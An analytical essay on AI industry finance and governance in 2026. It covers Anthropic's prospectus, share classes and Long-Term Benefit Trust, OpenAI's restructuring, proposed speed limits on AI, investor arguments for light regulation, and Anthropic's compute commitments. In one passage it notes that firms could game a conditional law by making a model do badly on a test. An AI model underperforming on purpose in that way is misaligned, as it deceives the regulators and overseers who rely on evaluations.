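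Anthropic seems to have needed investors' money less to cover its costs than to secure compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so customers had apparently covered most of its costs. By his count, Anthropic had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, and suppliers would hardly have accepted such promises from a company without large reserves.

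The research part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can study frontier models if a company gives them access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and interviewed its researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, Anthropic gave this access voluntarily and redacted much of the resulting report.

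The rest of the case can fail in four ways. Customers may not reward safety, rivals may copy only the cheap safety measures, a careful leading company may do more harm by speeding up the race than good by being careful, and that company may become less careful as it grows.

### Customers and rivals

Customers' money funds safety work. Anthropic used 6% of its AI research compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A stronger claim is that customers choose safer models, which makes caution profitable. Anthropic's prospectus describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

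That is plausible for ordinary product faults but, for the reasons in the previous section, much less so for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a small piece of evidence. Its revenue grew 45% over the quarter, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz connects this with a period when users found its models worse than its rivals'. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time.

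The evidence that rivals copy good practice is better. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and Mowshowitz worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may name a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

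In a public example from September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with much the same access as employees), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. So rivals do copy each other's safety commitments quickly, but inspectors cost far less than a slowdown. Mowshowitz also finds that the companies have not given the inspectors the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

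A company does not need Anthropic's history, or a clear lead, to start a good practice. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a training run will be safe, before large runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hopes other companies will build on the idea, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

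### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei published his call for a slowdown while METR was still doing the research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

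Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, pushes others to race too, while the safety standard it sets for them is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that builds better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

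Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's presence speeds up other AI companies. Whether the world is safer because Anthropic exists is a separate question from whether it should now drop back. In most of the models in the previous section, an extra competitor increases the danger, though without Anthropic some of its staff and capital would have gone to other frontier companies. The models are more favorable to Anthropic on the second question. In Gan's, one company's restraint brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. Someone could therefore regret the founding of Anthropic and still want it to stay at the frontier.

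### Anthropic's protection from its investors

Growth brings in investors who may object when caution costs money, and Anthropic's founders built a legal structure to resist them. The structure is based on the public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company must serve the company's interests, which usually means its shareholders' returns. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those returns against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

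This legal structure lets directors be cautious more than it requires them to be. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that the law protects Anthropic's directors if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. The law requires no independent audit, and courts have decided very few cases. Shareholders can sue over neglect of the purpose if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. For Anthropic, 2% would be about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold is the one that matters. It equals about 24,000 shares at the offer price. People who are harmed but own no shares cannot bring such a suit.

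The second layer is the division of votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
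| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore outvote every other shareholder on general matters.

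Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and are meant to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. At first, the trust could elect one of the company's five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original terms, under which that number would rise to three as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets. This reverses the usual pattern, in which founders give up control as they raise money.

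The Trust's majority is less secure than the table suggests, because the founders can probably block it. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust fills three of the board's seven seats, and shareholders, in practice the founders, fill another three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee has to agree, and the founders will probably control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has already used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee.

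Before Anthropic published the details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as giving that power to the founders and employees together. If that is right, outside investors cannot take control of the Trust, but the people it is supposed to check can remove its authority.

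Public shareholders have little recourse if the Trust fails to do its job. To enforce the trust agreement in court, they would need to hold 10% of the eligible votes for at least a year and throughout the case, as Rohan Sharma, who advises on AI standards, points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026). At the offer price, that stake would be worth on the order of $100 billion. Investors knew these terms and still paid $81 billion for shares, so a frontier company can evidently raise very large sums without giving investors control, especially if it is growing as fast as Anthropic was.

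### OpenAI's restructuring and SoftBank's condition

OpenAI had less freedom to set terms. It began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled and that capped investors' returns. By the end of 2024 it planned to turn that company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and to end the non-profit's control.

The $40 billion round of March 2025 set a deadline for OpenAI's conversion, which would change its governance. SoftBank agreed to arrange the whole sum, with other investors providing $10 billion of it. The first $10 billion was due in April and the other $30 billion around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not completed the conversion by December 31, 2025, SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion.

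The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have blocked the change. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all and also become a large shareholder. The conversion took effect on October 28. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and kept the power to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. SoftBank paid the remaining money in December.

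SoftBank got the ordinary shares and the deadline it wanted, but the non-profit kept control. The episode is good evidence that investors can push a frontier company to change its legal form. It also suggests that public officials, who do not need the company's shares to rise, can limit how far the change goes. It is less clear how much the Foundation's control matters, since almost the same people sat on its board and the company's when the conversion took effect.

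On paper, one of OpenAI's rules is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, in matters of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests.

### Founders who want to win

A structure that protects founders from shareholders does not restrain the founders' own wish to win. Michael Hiltzik makes this objection in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, comparing Anthropic's stated purpose to Google's early motto, "Don't be evil". Seven years after Google listed its shares, US regulators charged it with deceiving users about their privacy. Anthropic's seven founders also have money at stake. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, worth roughly $20 billion per founder at the offer price, though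 they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Hiltzik puts Anthropic's non-cancellable compute commitments at roughly $500 billion, well below Mowshowitz's total but still many times the company's yearly revenue. Revenue has to keep growing to pay for them, whether or not the founders control the board.

The best test so far of whether caution survives growth is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company thinks its models need. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to hold back a model if its safeguards were not ready, with some room for exceptions, such as when a rival had gone ahead without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with published goals on which it grades itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",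 as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. His reason was competition, which no class of share protects against, rather than pressure from shareholders.

The current policy leaves the final decision on risk to the chief executive and one other officer. Sharma describes an exception. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because rivals would create much the same danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, which gives the Trust a say when the competitive argument is most tempting.

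Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Amodei's September essay supports this reading, since Anthropic committed on its own to only the first of the essay's three steps, embedded evaluators. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Anthropic has since gone a little further than Mowshowitz expected by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

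The defence is reasonable up to a point, but every company can use it. When OpenAI paused some of its work in September, it also complained that this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Proposals for common limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both say the solution is a limit that binds everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and said it would work only if the leading companies joined and could prove they were complying, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In November, each company published a more specific proposal.

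OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. For *N* tokens, if *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

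If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means a better model. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this on November 30. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safeguards improve and people become more capable. They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor what a model does. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked every frontier company to promise the same, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises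 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Perplexity has a serious weakness as a speed limit. It measures progress in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, but not what the model gains from later training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, despite almost three years of rapid progress between them. A perplexity limit alone would have missed most of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, and OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

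Amodei's proposal, published the same day, relies on law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the use of AI to build its successors and the overall pace of progress. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. OpenAI would leave the standards to an agreement between companies. Its essay does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

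Amodei's version fits the two companies' reasoning better. If a company would lose too much by slowing down alone, it would also lose too much by keeping an agreement that its rivals may be secretly breaking. The White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has the same problem because it has no legal force.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to a private agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead suggests that companies could test each other's models, share incident reports and agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Regulators might treat some of this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and Felstead argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating. He wants Congress or the regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation are legal.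 Altman thinks companies can start without waiting for an exemption, while Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination will need the government's support.

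## The view that capital should flow freely and rules should stay light

Many investors oppose any limit, whether by agreement or law, on how fast companies may develop AI. The most prominent of them is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture firm that has stakes in many AI startups and joined OpenAI's $122 billion funding round. Some scholars with no such stake also think it is too early, or futile, to regulate how companies build frontier models.

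Andreessen Horowitz gains when AI companies rise in value and loses if rules hold them back, though its arguments for light rules could still be right. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm's politics simply follow its portfolio. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, lists 18 of its investments that stricter rules could hurt, including AI companion apps and a platform for deepfake models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before any other outsider when they consider AI policy. The firm also helped launch a $100 million super PAC.

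### What the investors propose

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), say they speak for tech startups, which they call "Little Tech". They name bad government policy as the biggest threat to startups, and they fear regulatory capture, in which large companies help write rules that new rivals cannot afford to follow. The label fits the firm only partly. The firm has invested in OpenAI, which is a large company, and Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

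Their main principle is that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. Writing for the firm, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but it does not dictate how companies make them.

*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z's programme, has nine parts. Congress would confirm that laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection apply when someone uses AI to break them. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Small developers would get access to public compute and data. A federal office would test models for dangers such as helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Developers of the more powerful models would publish a sheet of "AI model facts" listing who built the model, its release date, the period its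 training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and terms of service.

The fact sheet leaves out safety test results and incidents. The roadmap also does not specify what a company would have to do if the federal office found a dangerous ability in its model.

The hammer comparison works well for fraud, where a person misuses a tool, but badly for the loss of control that Gan models. That danger comes from the AI itself and could arise before any customer has used it, so punishing the company afterwards would be too late.

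### The benefits of wide use

The best reason for light rules is that AI does the most good when many people use it, and private investors are paying to make that possible. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, points to faster drug discovery, more accurate diagnosis and better weather forecasts. These benefits are already arriving, so delay also does harm.

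Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) give a more general economic version of the argument in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. They note that inventors capture only part of the value of their work, because others build on it. Companies therefore tend to do too little research, and heavy liability or bans make the shortfall worse. But a company that bears no liability also has a reason to rush an unsafe product to market. Both problems can occur together, but given how much investors put into frontier companies in 2026, I think haste is the more plausible worry there.

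This argument also conflicts somewhat with the plan to regulate only use, because if the benefits come from use, rules on use are the ones most likely to delay them. Andreessen and Horowitz say productivity has grown more slowly since the 1970s despite computers and the internet, and they partly blame regulatory capture in health care, education and housing. If they are right, reforming the rules in those sectors would do more to spread the benefits of AI than exempting OpenAI from a safety-report requirement.

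### What compliance costs small firms

A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with a new rule, while some startups have no full-time lawyer. The fixed cost of complying therefore takes a bigger share of a small firm's budget, and a rule aimed at large companies may protect them from competition.

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, offers three numbers:

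- PerceptIn, a self-driving startup, budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 per deployment project, and went out of business.
- Compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system.
- A 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%.

None of these three numbers is good evidence about American AI laws. Self-driving vehicles also have to meet road safety rules, which probably explain part of PerceptIn's bill. The 17% seems to come from a 2021 estimate for the EU's AI Act, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites as "up to 17%", so it is a maximum for a different law. The third number appears to come from *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article in the student journal Kennedy School Review. If revenue is unchanged, a 200% rise in compliance costs can take 20 points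 off the margin only if compliance already took 10% of revenue, which is a lot for a young software company.

Older regulation provides better evidence, and some of it supports the investors. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, review research on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. One study of 61 countries found that firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost 8% of their profits on average. Small tech firms lost more, while big IT service providers showed no significant decline. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues for stronger AI rules but concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, disproportionately burdened small banks.

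However, small firms do not always spend the most per employee on compliance. Researchers writing in Fortune (2024) found that American firms with around 500 employees spend 47% more per employee than small firms and 18% more than large ones, which implies that large firms spend about 25% more than small ones (1.47 ÷ 1.18). One reason is that some rules apply only to firms above a certain size.

AI laws can also have thresholds that exempt smaller companies and less powerful models. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only the largest AI companies and a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the tech industry fought it anyway, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and eight Democratic members of Congress opposed it to protect California's "innovation economy". a16z also wants to exempt less powerful models,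 so the two sides agree in principle on having a threshold. A rule that applies only to companies spending billions on compute imposes almost no direct costs on a startup with three employees.

It could still harm startups indirectly, because many build their products on frontier models and might have to wait longer for them. The trade group ACT, the App Association, surveyed small technology companies and found that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays. More than a third had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that 60% had made no such changes. Such delays are plausible, but a survey by an interested group cannot establish how much harm they do.

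### Fifty sets of rules or one

American states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and at least 145 became law, according to the Fortune opinion piece. The maker of a hiring tool must keep records for four years and test for bias in California, write an impact assessment in Colorado, and pay for an independent audit in New York City. The rules also use different definitions. Job applicants seem unlikely to gain enough from these differences to justify the extra work.

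Perault's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025) argues that Congress should set the rules for AI models, as it did for telecommunications, and leave the states to police harmful conduct. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and issued an executive order against state AI laws a month later. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argues that overriding state laws will still take a deal between the parties. A Republican and a Democrat attempted one in June 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the largest developers (Your AI Reference, 2026).

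As that draft suggests, a national rule need not be light. A federal law as strict as the strictest state's would also end the patchwork, whereas a law that only blocked state rules would leave frontier developers with hardly any AI-specific duties. The investors' plan would do little for the maker of the hiring tool, because both a16z's proposal and the draft Act would leave rules on use to the states. The company would probably still face all three sets of requirements.

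Clear rules can also encourage investment. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find mixed evidence on whether regulation harms innovation, but fairly consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially in small firms. A company that cannot predict the rules often has good reason to delay spending it cannot undo. In the United States, the first medical device of a new kind spends about a third longer in approval than later ones, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that Trump's order may itself add uncertainty. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), another opinion piece, says nobody knows where the legal lines are, and urges Congress not to let the dispute over state laws delay a federal law.

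Abiri goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the evidence for this is limited. Funding rose by 15% for British financial startups that joined a regulatory "sandbox", where firms test products under a regulator's supervision. This shows the value of access to the regulator more than the value of strict rules. In a survey, 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but they were asked about digital assets, not AI.

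There is little direct evidence on how regulation affects AI investment. Frontier safety laws in California and New York took effect in 2026, and American AI companies raised record sums that year. The laws evidently did not drive investors away, though nobody knows how much they would have invested without the laws.

Investors most often cite Europe when they warn against heavy regulation. Horowitz said in 2024 that Europeans had "basically eliminated almost all innovation" through excessive precaution, quoted in Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024). In a survey reported in ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, nearly a quarter of European founders said compliance took more than 30% of their budgets, and 24% had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. The European Commission's research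 centre puts actual relocations at only 3.3% to 4.3% of venture-backed startups. Europe also has smaller venture capital markets and a separate legal system in each country. Its shortage of large technology companies is much older than the AI Act of 2024, so the Act cannot be the main cause.

### Rules aimed at the wrong target

The scholars' argument for waiting to regulate is stronger than the investors' argument about cost. The EU's first draft of the AI Act came out in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the draft was more than 100 pages long but didn't contain the words "large language model" or "generative".

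Early rules can also lock in a poor technology. In the 1950s, engineers were researching dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not think they were the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis therefore generally prefer liability after harm occurs, and would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms.

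In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes how changes in AI repeatedly overtook the AI Act. The Act first targeted particular uses of AI, but then general-purpose models arrived. Legislators added a threshold based on training compute, but developers then found that models improved with more compute spent on answering each question. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knew enough to write comprehensive rules.

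However, Leicht wrote this in July 2025, just after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a freeze on state AI laws, and he welcomed the vote. He argues that reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations make sense whatever form AI takes, and that they help governments see where it is heading. The case for waiting thus supports more disclosure than the investors offer. AI has also kept moving in the direction Leicht then thought likely, towards agents trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so what legislators have to regulate is more predictable than he feared.

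One compromise is to pass a law now that takes effect later. *Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests starting some rules only when AI tools can do the compliance work, which would make complying cheaper for small firms. Leicht doubts that conditional laws work well. A vague condition leaves companies unsure when the rules will apply, and they can game a precise one, for example by making a model do badly on a test. A dangerous model might arrive before the compliance tools do. Waiting may also make rules harder to impose as the technology spreads, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

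### Losing ground to China

Perault cites DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model surprised American companies in January 2025, as proof that users will go elsewhere if rules slow American firms. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, argues more carefully, accepting domestic rules on how people use AI but objecting to attempts to restrain frontier development worldwide.

His main reason is that compliance would be hard to verify. A nuclear weapons programme needs enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors and satellites can find. A biological weapons programme leaves fewer traces, such as orders for suspicious DNA. AI leaves almost none, he argues, because anyone can buy or rent the chips, copy a model in seconds, and train one on a rented cluster that looks from outside like one used for weather forecasting. Countries also tend to break agreements that become burdensome.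 Democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret, so a treaty might restrain only the more trustworthy side.

This argument is convincing for small models but less so for frontier ones. Abiri cites an OpenAI estimate that a data centre drawing five gigawatts could cost $100 billion, and nobody can hide a facility that large. Inspectors would still struggle to tell what its chips were doing. Algorithmic progress also keeps lowering the compute needed to reach a given capability, so verification will probably get harder.

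The argument also depends on a lead being worth having. Abiri reports that on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are old, but Chinese developers are still only months behind. Koonin would reply that even a short lead matters if it decides who reaches dangerous capabilities first. But if knowledge spreads as easily as Koonin says, rules are not the main threat to that lead.

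China also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required security assessments of public generative AI services. Baidu waited about six months for approval of its chatbot, but many later models were approved within weeks. The rules mostly concern political content, so they are not a model for safety testing, but they show that a country can check AI services before release and stay close to the frontier.

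Industry-backed groups have cited the race with China to oppose laws that are much less relevant to it. The AI Now Institute traces the argument to the mid-2010s and finds it in campaigns against a federal privacy law and antitrust reform. The argument now also helps AI companies win subsidies and other state support. Whenever this argument is made, legislators should ask how much delay the particular rule would cause. Koonin himself would make frontier companies keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body that could demand changes. This would take little time from a lead of several months, while a year's halt by the United States alone could use up the whole lead.

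## The view that the boom is a bubble

People who call the AI boom a bubble think valuations depend on future profits that will probably not arrive. On this view, the record investment reflects investors' hopes and is poor evidence of lasting progress. Some history supports them. AI venture funding fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period.

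Investors are certainly hoping for large profits. If those who bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion want a return of 10% a year for ten years and receive no dividends, the company would have to be worth about $3.9 trillion ($1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰) at the end of that period. At a valuation of 25 times yearly profit, it would need to make about $156 billion a year, compared with the $112 billion Apple made in its 2025 financial year.

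Small changes in these hopes move the price a lot. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

In Congress, most warnings of a bubble come from Democrats. Senator Elizabeth Warren has compared AI borrowing to the lead-up to the 2008 financial crisis. The European Central Bank is more cautious. It thinks share prices depend on "ambitious earnings expectations" that financing problems or cheaper AI models could upset, as The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports.

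### Suppliers who invest in their customers

*Future in motion*, by Muppidi and Huang, reports that Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services. Money spent this way counts as both AI investment and cloud revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. A cloud provider's stake can also raise its reported profit. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion pretax gain on its investment after a funding round nearly tripled Anthropic's valuation in September 2025.

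The deals have since become larger and more complicated. In 2026 Google agreed to invest another $10 billion in Anthropic. It also guaranteed Anthropic's lease payments at five data centres, which helped Anthropic get what amounts to a $35 billion loan for chips that Google itself develops, according to *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* (The Straits Times, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars).

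Broadcom, which helps Google design those chips, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover lease payments on them. Dina (2026) notes in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic's prospectus lists the loan as a potential conflict of interest. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may turn the debt into shares at 85% of the market price, so the loan becomes more expensive when Anthropic is less able to repay it.

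Broadcom also guarantees part of the debt in a $63 billion deal from October 2026, in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if $40 billion is outstanding, the guarantee covers up to $29 billion. If the equipment then sells for $15 billion, Broadcom pays $14 billion and the lenders lose $11 billion. The equipment might well sell for a low price, because other AI companies would probably be short of money too, and fewer customers can use Google's type of chip than Nvidia's.

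Broadcom's liability on this deal could reach about $43 billion. It had already guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier one, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, points out that such guarantees can make each lender safer while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

None of this is improper in itself. Car makers lend money to car buyers, and the arrangement works as long as the buyers earn enough to repay the loans. The bubble argument therefore depends on whether the AI companies' own customers will eventually pay enough.

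### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss, the gap between revenue and the cost of running the business, was $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but The Indian Express (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued financial instruments that can convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, the company owed the holders more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. For example, if an investor can convert a note into 100 shares and the share price rises from $10 to $30, the company records a $2,000 loss without paying any cash.

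Anthropic also makes money on serving customers. It spent $2.4 billion on this in those six months, and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The operating loss comes mainly from preparing future models.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, and its operating result went from a $974 million profit to a $567 million loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) says the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

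The companies' compute commitments are a better reason for worry. Anthropic usually reserves compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but about 80% of its revenue depends on how much its customers use Claude. Amodei has called the range of possible needs a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that "it's hard to avoid making a mistake".

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published counts of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to $895 billion, because they cover different contracts.

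| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $417bn | Agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years |
| $518bn | Deals with six partners in a confidential draft of the prospectus |
| $782–807bn | All the deals named in the public prospectus of October 26, some at their maximum or estimated value |
| $895bn | Anthropic's own total, published a week later, for contracts running to 2045 |

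The lowest count of Anthropic's computing commitments is Fortune's $417 billion, as summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Adding $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 raises the total to as much as $567 billion. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, probably by mistake, since Anthropic agreed several of its largest deals in 2026.

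CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) breaks down the $518 billion total reported by Reuters. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $413.7 billion, or 80%, which Anthropic generally owes whether or not it uses the compute. The rest consists of up to $84.5 billion for xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for the chip company AMD.

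By late October Anthropic had enlarged the xAI and Microsoft deals, and the public prospectus named two more suppliers, Nscale and Lambda. These changes and the reserved capacity account for nearly all of the rise to $807 billion. Anthropic's own total of $895 billion leaves out the reserved capacity and AMD because neither has a fixed price. With them, the total would exceed $1 trillion.

When Anthropic's payments fall due matters more than their total. It owes about $70 billion in the year to September 2027, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing raised another $81 billion. A further $378 billion is due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Compute cost 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need revenue of about $211 billion a year, roughly three times its third-quarter pace.

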